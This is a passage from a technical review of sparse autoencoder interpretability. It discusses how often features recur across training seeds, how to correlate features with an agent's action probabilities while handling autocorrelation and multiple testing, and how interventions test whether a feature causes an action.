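The reappearance rate, averaged over a dictionary, is the share of features that have a match in a typical other run, so it is the same kind of number as the 42% for Pythia. The encoder condition makes the Pythia figure somewhat stricter. The experiments also differ in model, layer and dictionary size, any of which can change the result a great deal. The choice between one-to-one and best-match pairing doesn't explain the gap between the two figures, since both teams tried both rules and got nearly the same matches.

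Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 features on a language model that reasons step by step before it answers. They averaged the activations over each sentence of its reasoning so that the features would capture kinds of reasoning step. Across the ten pairs of runs from five seeds, an average of 93.3% of features matched, or 14 out of 15, with a mean cosine of 0.886. With so few features, each has to account for a large part of the variation between sentences, and there are few ways to divide it up. The result supports this particular list of reasoning steps, but it doesn't show how often features would recur in dictionaries a thousand times as large.

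### What raises or lowers the share

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings one at a time. SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds when they had larger dictionaries or allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap.

Later studies also found that features are less stable when more of them are active at once. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. On a smaller Pythia model, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable with 64 active at once, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. Most features in the SAE with 256 active never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. Longer training also has limits, as the unstable share in the GPT-2 experiment levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion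 tokens.

The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. In the fourth layer of GPT-2, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. In the seventh layer of Pythia-160M, the same change raised it from 6% to 47%.

Studies disagree about whether classic SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of activations. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the classic type, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared the two at similar sparsity. In the GPT-2 experiment, 81% of the classic SAE's features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, but its reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance in the activations compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

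Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia-160M. Their TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 and, along with a close variant, ranked highest of seven types, above the classic type. They tuned each type for the highest PW-MCC, so an SAE tuned for other purposes may well score lower. This doesn't explain the reversed order, since every type was tuned the same way. A likelier reason is that PW-MCC is averaged over the whole dictionary, and the classic SAE had many features that rarely fired and matched poorly across seeds, which lowered its mean.

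Rare features are generally less stable. In the same TopK experiment, features that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most active ones reached 0.96. A rare feature has little influence on the training loss, so training constrains its direction less.

Frequency alone is a weak predictor of whether an individual feature is stable, though, and Lim and colleagues looked for a better one that needs only one run. They calculated six statistics for each feature and trained a simple classifier to tell stable features from unstable ones. They scored it by the probability that a random stable feature ranks above a random unstable one, where 0.5 is chance. Frequency scored 0.61, and all six statistics together scored 0.87. The best single statistic, at 0.82, was neighbour crowding, the mean cosine between a feature's decoder vector and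 its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

Features in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find the same isolated directions but different directions in crowded regions. Networks may devote many directions to important concepts, which SAEs then find in every run. Alternatively, a crowded region could contain so many vectors that one of them is bound to pass the matching threshold. The activations of matched features are evidence against this second explanation, because they agreed most closely in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, with a median correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

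The predictor has practical limits. Lim and colleagues left out every feature that matched in only one of the two other runs, so they never tested their classifier on the doubtful cases. A classifier fitted on Pythia scored 0.41 on GPT-2, worse than chance, but 0.77 after they rescaled the statistics to the new model. Researchers also still have to train several SAEs once to get the labels.

### What a handful of runs can establish

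Suppose "key visible" has a match in both of two other runs. If its true reappearance rate is $p$, the chance of two matches is $p^2$, which is still 5% when $p$ is only $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$. The 95% lower bound on the rate is therefore 0.22. A feature that usually fails to reappear could easily have produced this result. The same reasoning gives bounds for other numbers of runs:

| Other runs | Lower bound if the feature matches in all | Upper bound if it matches in none |
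|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The maze example has five agents, so each feature can be matched in four other runs. Even if a feature matches in all four, its true recurrence rate could be just under one half. To show that the rate is at least 0.95, researchers would need 59 other runs, with a match in every one.

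These bounds treat each feature in isolation, and knowledge of the whole dictionary can improve on them. Suppose that 70% of features reappear with probability 0.95 and the other 30% with probability 0.3, which gives a mean close to the GPT-2 figure. About 90% of the first group will match in both of two extra runs, compared with 9% of the second, so 96% of the features that match twice belong to the first group. Two extra runs can therefore sort a dictionary roughly into stable and unstable features if the rates have two peaks. That is an assumption about the network and the type of SAE, and the evidence for it comes from language models, not maze agents.

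When Lim and colleagues labelled features using four other runs instead of two, the score for predicting those labels from neighbour crowding rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Noise in labels from few runs may also explain this improvement.

The threshold also adds noise if many features score close to it. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, studied this with artificial data. They drew 384 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, built each data point from three of them, and trained SAEs with three seeds. They scored each true feature by its highest absolute cosine with any decoder vector and counted it as recovered if the score was at least 0.927, a threshold that depends on how close together the true features are.

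The three seeds had nearly the same mean score (0.902, 0.907 and 0.901), but the share of features recovered was 25%, 33% and 22%. Of all features, 55% were recovered by some seeds but not others, close to the 59% expected if each seed had recovered features independently at those rates. Which features were recovered was therefore largely a matter of luck. Two of the runs differed by only 12 in the number of features recovered, but 134 features were recovered in one run but not the other.

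Almost all of this turnover comes from the strict threshold. At 0.8, each seed recovered at least 97% of the features. The 0.7 threshold for real SAEs should be safer where the cosines form two clusters, because fewer features lie near the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues varied this threshold and found that raising it made every type of SAE look less stable but didn't change their ranking by stability. A study that names individual features as stable should still report their cosines, so readers can see which ones barely passed.

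### Why recurrence might be a sign of meaning

If a network has a definite set of features, there is a theoretical reason to expect separate runs to find the same ones. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem from sparse coding, which assumes that each activation vector is a combination of at most $k$ directions from a fixed set and that no vector can arise from two different combinations of that size. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct a sufficiently varied collection of these vectors without error, using $k$ features at a time, and that within each SAE's dictionary, too, no two such combinations give the same vector. Then the two SAEs have the same decoder vectors, apart from their order and scale.

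The two-neuron maze layer violates this condition if two of its directions can be active at once, because (1.4, 1.4) could then mean either a key and a door together or a dead end. Real SAEs also reconstruct imperfectly, and nobody can check whether the data are varied enough. The theorem explains why recurrence could be evidence of real structure, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular SAE. On artificial data that came close to meeting the theorem's conditions, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs learned directions with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true ones.

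In language models, recurring features are on average easier to describe. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then calculated a detection score, which measures how well a judge can tell from the description alone whether a text activates the feature. Features found by more seeds had higher scores. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same and found that perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

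Descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features were more often about phrases and their function, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

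Stable features also matter more to the network's output. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed what was left back into GPT-2. Unstable features fire less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more.

This last result is partly due to how SAEs learn. Leaving out a direction that accounts for much of the variation in the activations causes a large reconstruction error, so training strongly favours including it in every run, whether or not it corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A feature could therefore be stable because it is important for reconstruction, even if it is not meaningful. In the study by Lim and colleagues, a feature's contribution to reconstruction predicted its stability with a score of 0.80,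 almost as well as neighbour crowding did.

The clearest advantage of stability over descriptions appears in a null control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the resulting features still got high detection scores, because patterns in the text pass through even a random network, but hardly any recurred across seeds. Someone who looked only at the descriptions could have thought the model had learned these features, a mistake they would have caught by comparing SAEs trained with different seeds.

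### Features that don't recur but still have a meaning

Despite these averages, Paulo and Belrose found a substantial number of orphans with good descriptions. One orphan in their Pythia experiment responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, well above the average of 0.72, yet its closest partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. They picked this example for its high score, so it isn't typical. They conclude that any single SAE probably misses some interpretable features that another seed would have found.

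Spare capacity can make true features unstable too. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from 80. The learned features matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other with a PW-MCC of only 0.77. Several learned features can be reasonable versions of the same true one, and each run learns a different selection. So two runs can score low against each other even when both have found the true features.

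Runs can also agree on a region of activation space and divide it up differently. Suppose the unstable features of one run include the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another run has learned

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

These vectors are also perpendicular to one another and span the same space. But the highest cosine between a vector in the first set and one in the second is 2/3, just below the threshold, so all three features count as missing. Many bases, or sets of axes, span the same space, and different seeds produce different ones.

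Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable features were spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main directions of the unstable vectors in one run captured the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own. They also reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared at a rate of about 0.25.

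The evidence is less clear for GPT-2 than for the artificial case. The region of the unstable features effectively covers about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Where one does, it makes sense to interpret the region as a whole, because a label on any one feature describes only the axes learned in one run.

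They also tried to build a more stable dictionary by pooling the features of several runs and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained nearly as much of the variance as an ordinary one, but some of its features had drifted towards directions that reappear less often. Unstable directions evidently help somewhat with reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

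### Stability as a filter in a protein model

If recurrence signals meaning, researchers could save money by examining only the features that recur. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids (residues), and an SAE feature is active at some positions in the chain. Jedryszek and Crook measured a feature's stability as its mean cosine similarity with its partners in two other runs.

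A feature counted as interpretable if it passed an intruder test. A language model saw five stretches of protein with certain residues highlighted. The feature was active in four of them, and the model had to pick out the fifth. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and a feature passed if the model was right in at least half of the trials.

The judge evaluated 141 features, and 17 passed, or one in every 8.3. Of the 141, 17 had a stability of at least 0.5, and nine of these passed, or one in every 1.9. Filtering by stability thus reduced evaluations per success by a factor of 4.4 (95% interval 2.2 to 8.5) but lost eight of the 17 interpretable features. The sample came from features with fairly low activity, a range that Jedryszek and Crook chose after an earlier design had shown no benefit. Judging all 141 features cost less than $29, probably less than training the two extra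 SAEs.

A simpler filter, which requires only one SAE, found more of the interpretable features. For each feature, Jedryszek and Crook found the amino acid on which it fired most often and calculated what share of its active positions that amino acid made up. They call this share residue precision. A cutoff of 0.5 selected 25 features, of which 14 passed, about the same share as with the earlier filter. They thought of this filter after noticing the pattern in the same 141 features, so it still needs a test on new ones.

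The results also cast doubt on the language model as a judge. A mechanical rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids picked the intruder in 36% of trials, compared with 34% for the language model. Of the 17 features that passed the intruder test, 16 would have passed with this rule as the judge. When the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other four examples, the model did no better than chance. "Interpretable" in this experiment therefore mostly means "fires on one kind of amino acid", and the 4.4-fold saving shows that stability helps to find such features.

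A feature's stability across seeds has little to do with its biological interest. Jedryszek and Crook picked the feature that best captured each of a range of known concepts in 21 layers. Features for amino acid identity were shared across seeds 56% of the time, compared with 16% for local structure, such as helices, and 15% for annotated functions. Over all concepts, stability had a correlation of 0.51 with how well a feature captured its concept. Within each type of concept, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19, so most of the overall correlation came from the difference between easy and hard types.

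The stability filter did worst on the features a biologist would most want to keep, those that respond to functional sites. Of the five such features among the 17 interpretable ones, three were active where a protein binds zinc, one at binding sites that contain the amino acid lysine, and one at a short motif in enzymes called kinases. Checks against protein databases and known sequences supported all five descriptions. The kinase feature, for example, was 114 times as likely to fire on a histidine in that motif as on histidines in general. The filter kept only the lysine feature, whereas residue precision kept four of the five.

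Basis ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the losses. Jedryszek and Crook took the three zinc features, a fourth that had narrowly failed the intruder test, and the kinase feature, and checked whether the features active alongside each one spanned a similar space in the other runs. The overlap was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for features that detect a single amino acid. They found no sign of a shared space, but they may have missed one because they tested only five features and one way of forming the groups.

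How broadly a feature responds explains the pattern better. Seven of the 17 interpretable features responded to some degree to an amino acid wherever it occurred, and the filter kept six of them. The other ten responded to an amino acid only in particular contexts, and the filter kept three of those. In the maze, a feature for "key visible" resembles the broad kind, while one for "key behind a locked door on the left" resembles the narrow kind. A stability cut-off could easily discard the narrow feature even if its label were correct, so it is safer to use stability to choose which features to examine first than to choose which to discard.

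## Correlation between a feature and the policy's action probabilities

A feature can appear in every training run and still be unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Researchers test for a relationship by measuring whether the feature's activation varies with the probability the policy assigns to an action.

### Computing the score

For a feature with activation $z(s)$ in state $s$, and an action $a$, the usual measure is the Pearson correlation over the probe set:

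$$r = \frac{\sum_s \big(z(s) - \bar z\big)\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \bar\pi_a\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_s \big(z(s) - \bar z\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_s \big(\pi(a \mid s) - \bar\pi_a\big)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages over all probe states. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. In the maze example, 512 features and four actions give 2,048 correlations per run.

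The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Suppose a feature's activations in five states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and the probabilities of "right" are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The Pearson correlation is 0.80, because the point with activation 20 lies far from the line through the other four. The Spearman correlation is 1, because both lists have the same order. Using ranks limits the effect of a few very large activations. It helps less with rare SAE features, which are zero in most states. Those states all share one rank, so the score mostly reflects how the action probability differs between active and inactive states.

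Researchers can also correlate features with quantities other than action probabilities. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that play the board game Diplomacy and correlates features with reward or training stage. Of the scoring methods it compares, summing a feature's activations over an episode and taking the Spearman correlation gave the highest share of significant features. The other methods found qualitatively different features, so the study pooled the results.

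### Why rare features get low scores

The effect of rarity is easiest to see when a feature is either on or off, and researchers sometimes simplify SAE features this way. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) summed each feature's activations over a text and counted the feature as on if the total exceeded 1. These on/off values still classified texts better than two simpler baselines.

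For an on/off feature, the Pearson correlation becomes

$$r = \frac{(M_1 - M_0)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average probabilities of the action when the feature is on and off, $p$ is the share of states in which it is on, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the action's probability over all states.

Suppose all the keys in the probe set lie to the agent's right. When "key visible" is on, $\pi(\text{right})$ averages 0.80, and when it is off, 0.25. With $s = 0.30$ and the feature on in 10% of states,

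$$r = \frac{0.55 \times 0.30}{0.30} = 0.55$$

If the feature is on in only 1% of states and the other numbers stay the same, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ falls to about 0.10 and $r$ to 0.18. The agent's behaviour differs just as much when the feature is on, but the feature now accounts for 3% of the variance in $\pi(\text{right})$ instead of 30%.

Many SAE features are this rare. The feature DuPlessie found for moving left along the bottom of the Ms. Pacman screen was active on 1.05% of frames. If an action's average score differed by two standard deviations between frames with and without such a feature, $r$ would be only 0.20. A cut-off of, say, 0.3 would discard the feature and, like a stability filter, would tend to discard narrow features in general. Reporting $M_1 - M_0$ and $p$ next to $r$ lets readers tell a rare feature from a weakly related one.

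### Probabilities, logits and chosen actions

The four probabilities add up to 1, so their correlations with a feature depend on one another. If the logit for "up" rises from 2 to 3 while "right" stays at 1 and the other two at 0, the probability of "up" goes from 0.61 to 0.81 and the other three roughly halve. A feature that raises only the "up" logit will therefore tend to correlate negatively with the other three probabilities. A negative correlation with "left" may just mean that the feature raises the probability of another move.

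Logits avoid this problem, but they can change without affecting the policy. Only the differences between them matter, so adding 5 to all four leaves the action probabilities unchanged. A feature that tracks such a shared rise would correlate with every logit but be unrelated to behaviour. Subtracting each state's mean logit from all four removes the shared part. Logits also show differences that the softmax compresses. With two actions, raising the probability of one from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the difference between the logits to grow by 2.3, although the agent acts almost the same. Probabilities are better for describing behaviour, and centred logits are better for studying how strongly the network favours an action.

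Some agents have no action probabilities. DuPlessie's agent is a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward each of the nine joystick positions will bring, and those estimates take the place of logits. The SAE takes the last hidden layer as its input, so each feature adds a fixed amount per unit of activation to each estimate. Researchers can calculate that amount from the weights without measuring correlations. This calculation doesn't work for earlier layers.

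A third option is to record the action the agent took, as 1 for "right" and 0 for anything else. If the agent samples its actions from the policy, the sampling adds noise. In the maze example with $p$ at 10%, $\pi(\text{right})$ averages 0.305 over all states, so the zeros and ones have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.305 \times 0.695} \approx 0.46$, compared with 0.30 for the probabilities. The average difference between on and off states is still 0.55, so $r$ drops from 0.55 to about 0.36.

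Recorded actions may not come from the policy under study. DuPlessie's set-up had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action regardless of the network's output. In the maze, a recorded move shows only what the agent walking at the time did, whereas action probabilities are available for every agent in every state.

### What the correlation misses

The value of 0.55 depended on all the keys lying to the right. Suppose instead that keys lie equally often in each of the four directions, and that the agent moves towards a visible key with probability 0.80 and in each other direction with probability 0.067. Each action then has an average probability of 0.25 across states with a visible key. If the actions also average 0.25 when no key is visible, "key visible" has zero correlation with each action's probability, even though the key's position largely determines where the agent goes. Researchers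 could detect the relation by measuring the probability of moving towards the key, but only if they thought to measure it.

Both Pearson and Spearman correlations also miss relations that rise and then fall. Suppose a corridor has a turning on the right, and a feature's activation is 0 before the turning, 1 at it and 2 beyond it. If the three positions are equally common and $\pi(\text{right})$ averages 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, both correlations are zero. The correlation ratio, $\eta^2$, detects the relation. It is the share of the variance in $\pi(\text{right})$ that lies between group averages when states are grouped by activation. Here the variance between groups is 0.08 and the total variance is $0.30^2 = 0.09$, so $\eta^2$ is 0.89. For continuous activations, researchers have to choose the groups, and using many small ones raises $\eta^2$ by chance.

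The choice of states can also create a correlation that has little to do with the feature's role. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) relates the features of a robot policy to success or failure instead of to actions. For each feature, the researchers took the 30 recordings with the strongest sustained activation and counted the successes. For one feature, only one of the 30 succeeded, compared with about half of all 500 recordings. But the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. The robot succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a desk organiser and 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that only detects moka pots would also be associated with failure. The failures for this feature came from four tasks, so one hard task can't explain the result, though several could. In the maze, researchers can reduce this problem by subtracting each maze's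 average activation and average action probability before computing $r$.

### Ten thousand states that count as a thousand

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations. With 10,000 of them, $|r|$ above about 0.02 would be significant at the 5% level. But neighbouring states are similar and the policy's action probabilities change gradually, so the observations are not independent and this threshold is too low.

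Lag-one autocorrelation measures this persistence as the correlation between a series and the same series one step later. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review ways to correct for it. The oldest, which Bartlett proposed in 1935, replaces the number of observations $N$ with an effective sample size:

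$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1 - \rho_z\rho_\pi}{1 + \rho_z\rho_\pi}$$

where $\rho_z$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the lag-one autocorrelations of the activation and the action probability. If both are 0.9, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{0.19}{1.81} \approx 1{,}050$$

and the threshold for significance rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The correlation of 0.18 for the rare key feature is still clearly significant, but one of 0.04 isn't. The formula contains only the product of the two autocorrelations, so a persistent feature needs no correction if the action probability changes independently from step to step.

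Afyouni and colleagues measured the size of the error by correlating brain scan activity from a region in one person's brain with 114 regions in another person's, where no real relation should exist. About 35% of the correlations looked significant before correction and 2.6% after.

Bartlett's formula assumes that each series depends on its past only through the previous step. If a feature responds to the colour of the walls, it may keep the same value for a whole episode. If the action probabilities also depend mainly on the maze, the 10,000 states count as little more than 100 observations, one per episode. The threshold is then about 0.20, and the correlation of 0.18 is no longer significant. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a more general correction that includes the autocorrelation at every lag. It estimates the variance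 of $r$ from the data and, when the estimate is negative, uses the value for independent observations instead.

The formula also assumes that the true correlation is zero, so it suits a test of whether any relation exists, but not a confidence interval around an $r$ of 0.55. Afyouni and colleagues found that the existing corrections fail when two series are correlated, and derived one that also includes the correlations between the series at different lags.

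### A dispute about neurons

Neuroscientists had the same problem when they looked for neurons that represent the value of an action. Studies had reported such neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in choosing actions. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and compared them with the action values of an unrelated simulated learner. The standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although only about 10% should have passed at the significance level used. When they compared real neurons with values from the unrelated simulation, the test classified 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats as action-value neurons.

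Doubling the length of the experiment didn't help. More trials lower the threshold for significance as if each one were new evidence, but each adds much less when the firing rate drifts without returning to an average.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's relation to values from its own session with its relation to values from other sessions. In recordings from an earlier study, this reduced the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied that the test can be too strict. Sessions in their own experiments had similar reward schedules, so values from other sessions resembled those from the neuron's own session. They used four tests based on shuffled or simulated data, all with false-positive rates near 5%, and still found action-value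 signals in several brain areas, including the striatum.

Both arguments apply to the maze. Shuffling whole episodes, as for the overlap scores, guards against slow drift, but it also discounts any real relation that arises because every episode starts in the same corridor.

### Testing 2,048 pairs

Even with the right sample size, testing 512 features against four actions at the 5% level gives about 100 false positives if no feature is related to any action. Treating the 10,000 states as independent raises that to about 1,075, more than half of the 2,048 tests. These counts are averages, and the actual number can vary widely because features overlap and the four action probabilities depend on one another.

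The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 2,048 tests and an effective sample of 1,050, a correlation needs an $r$ of about 0.13 to be significant. The rare key feature still passes, but many weaker relations would not. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

A related error is to search the table for the feature with the strongest correlation and then report its $r$ from the same data, which will overstate the relation. Among 2,048 pairs with no real relation, the largest $|r|$ would typically be around 0.11. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes this reuse of data as circular analysis, or "double dipping". The remedy in the maze is to choose features on 50 of the episodes and measure their correlations on the other 50. Splitting by single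 states would put near-copies of the same state in both halves.

### What else a correlated feature could represent

Suppose a feature correlates with $\pi(\text{right})$, even on new episodes. The feature could detect a key on the right, estimate the reward for going right, or represent the decision to go right. These quantities vary together across most states, so the correlation alone can't show which one the feature represents.

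Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found this confusion in the studies of the striatum too. They simulated neurons that represented only the probability of choosing an action, in a learner that never computed action values. When they fitted action values to the learner's behaviour, 38% of the neurons correlated significantly with exactly one of the two actions' values, which the standard method counts as evidence that a neuron represents that value. The neurons were related to both values, in opposite directions, but often only one of the two correlations was significant.

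A feature that correlates significantly with only one action isn't necessarily specific to that action. For example, if the significance threshold is an absolute correlation of 0.06, a feature's correlation of 0.07 with "right" is significant and its correlation of −0.05 with "left" is not. To show that the feature is specific to "right", researchers would have to test the difference between the two correlations directly. To tell whether the feature tracks a key on the right or the decision to move right, they could look for states in which a wall blocks the way to a visible key on the right. Interventions such as ablation or amplification can test whether the feature influences the move.

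A feature can also represent more than one of these quantities. In the recordings that Shin and colleagues analysed, many neurons responded to a mixture of action values, their difference and their sum.

### Continuous actions

A robot arm doesn't choose from four moves. At each step its policy outputs several numbers, such as how far to move in each direction and whether to close the gripper. *Beyond Task Success* measures the link between a feature and such actions with a score called Action Predictiveness. It fits a straight line from the feature's activation to each number in a short segment of coming actions, and calculates the share of the total variation that these lines explain:

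$$\text{AP} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|A_t - \hat{A}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|A_t - \bar{A}\|^2}$$

$A_t$ is the list of all numbers in the segment, $\hat{A}_t$ is the prediction from the feature, and $\bar{A}$ is the average segment. AP equals $r^2$ if there is a single action number, and otherwise it is the average of the $r^2$ values for each number, weighted by variance. A feature that has a correlation of 0.5 with the gripper and none with six other, equally variable numbers gets an AP of $0.25/7 \approx 0.04$. Because of the weighting, a change of units can alter the score unless researchers first put all the numbers on a common scale.

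The study applied this score to seven robot policies, and the averages over active features ranged from 0.001 to 0.016. For a single action number, these would correspond to correlations of about 0.03 to 0.13. Low averages are expected if a typical feature is rare or relates to only one part of the movement. Chance alone can produce values near the bottom of this range, because fitting a line to 1,000 independent observations with no real relation explains about 0.1% of the variance on average. The study mentions fitting and scoring on separate data as a way to avoid this inflation of the score.

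Differences between policies are also hard to interpret. LingBot-VA, which had the highest average correlation, had features that were active on 63% of time steps on average. Cosmos had an average correlation of 0.004, and its features were active on 0.2% of time steps. Part of the gap in correlation may therefore come from how rarely Cosmos's features were active.

The study also defines the segment in two ways, starting it at the step after the activation in the main text but at the activation step in the appendix, which includes the current action. Robot movements are smooth, so a feature that tracks only the current movement will predict the next few steps quite well under either definition.

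The study combines Action Predictiveness with six other scores, such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active and how long it stays active, and trains a classifier on them to sort features into three types. "Memorized" features belong to a few particular episodes, "reactive" ones describe what is happening now, and "predictive" ones carry information about what comes next. A high Action Predictiveness score made the classifier more likely to label a feature "reactive" and slightly less likely to label it "predictive", despite the score's name. This fits the point about smooth movements.

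On one of the two sets of tasks, the classifier agreed with labels from manual inspection in 90.5% of cases. That figure overstates the evidence, because whoever assigned the labels had looked at the same seven scores the classifier received. One of the seven scores also seems to contain an error, because the study defines it as something like a probability but reports averages between 23 and 40 for some policies. The study describes its evidence as associative, not causal.

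### When training builds the correlation in

The way researchers train the SAE can also produce a correlation. Tan and colleagues studied an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR) by moving objects of different shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which bucket accepts each shape. Each shape's bucket differs between the two rules, so the agent can try a move and switch to the other rule if the game rejects it.

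The extra term in their SAE's training objective, which rewards it for predicting the agent's logits, is

$$\alpha\,\|G(\mathbf{z}) - \boldsymbol{\ell}\|^2, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

where $G$ is a linear function and $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ the list of logits. If researchers correlate these features with the logits or action probabilities, a high value therefore partly shows that the training worked, and isn't independent evidence that the agent's network represents its choices in this form.

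Tan and colleagues measured how well features matched properties of the chosen move, such as its bucket or the shape of the object, but didn't report correlations. A feature's precision for a property is the share of decisions with that property among those where the feature is active. For each property, they selected all features above a required precision and calculated recall, the share of decisions with the property where at least one selected feature was active. Recall, averaged over required precisions from 0.30 to 0.98, was 1.000 for buckets and 0.824 for shapes.

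The third term should help most with the bucket, because the bucket is part of the action. But the agent's network has to represent the bucket in some form to choose it, so the features might have matched it without the third term. Training a second SAE with $\alpha = 0$ on the same activations would show how much the term contributes.

Perfect recall also came with many false positives. Each feature selected for a bucket had to have a precision of at least 0.8, but together the selected features had a precision of only 0.513. Almost half the decisions on which at least one of them was active involved a different bucket. This can happen because the features tend to be active on the same decisions inside the bucket but on different decisions outside it.

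A feature can have high precision for an action but a low correlation with it. Suppose the agent uses a certain bucket in 25% of its decisions, and a feature is active on 2% of decisions with a precision of 0.8. By the formula for on/off features, its correlation with that bucket is only 0.18. Tan and colleagues describe a similarly specific feature, which is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, which suggests that the agent is testing one of the two rules. The feature's correlation with bucket 1 would not show whether the agent chose the bucket to test a rule or, later in the episode, because it already knew the rule.

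Jin and colleagues find key moments in the recorded motion of the robot's arm without using the SAE's activations, then look for features that relate to those moments. This avoids one source of circularity, because the choice of moments can't favour any particular feature. The search still covers many features, so the best matches need checking on new recordings.

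## Testing whether a feature changes the action

Suppose keys in the maze usually lie to the agent's right, at the end of an open passage. The feature "key visible" then correlates with the probability of "right", even if the later layers don't use it and use another feature, "passage open on the right", instead. As long as keys and open passages appear together, the correlation can't show which feature affects the action. To find out, researchers have to change the "key visible" feature itself and see whether the agent's choice changes.

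### Three explanations of one correlation

A feature may correlate with an action because it drives the action, or because both follow from the state, as with the key and the passage. The network may also compute the feature after it has determined the action, so that the feature only reflects the result. This can happen in robot policies that build up an action in several passes and feed each draft back into the network. In one such policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, Ahmed and colleagues found that 57–59% of the variance in one layer's activations on the last pass was a copy of the action being generated.

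The explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

| Explanation | Ablate "key visible" | Add a key on the right, leave the passages alone | Edit an earlier layer so that the agent prefers "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature drives action | "Right" becomes less likely | Feature turns on, "right" becomes more likely | Feature stays on |
| Both follow from the state | No change | Feature turns on, "right" stays the same | Feature stays on |
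| Feature records the decision | No change | Feature changes only if the decision does | Feature turns off |

Ablation alone can't distinguish a common cause from a record of the decision, which is why the other two columns are useful.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reduces the problem of the key and the passage to two numbers that are always equal, with an output that depends only on the second. Raising the first number would not change the output, even though a line fitted to predict the output from that number has a slope of 1. More generally, the paper proves that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded data never vary, the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

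### Changing a feature and measuring the effect

To edit feature $i$ of an SAE, researchers add a multiple of its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the layer's activations:

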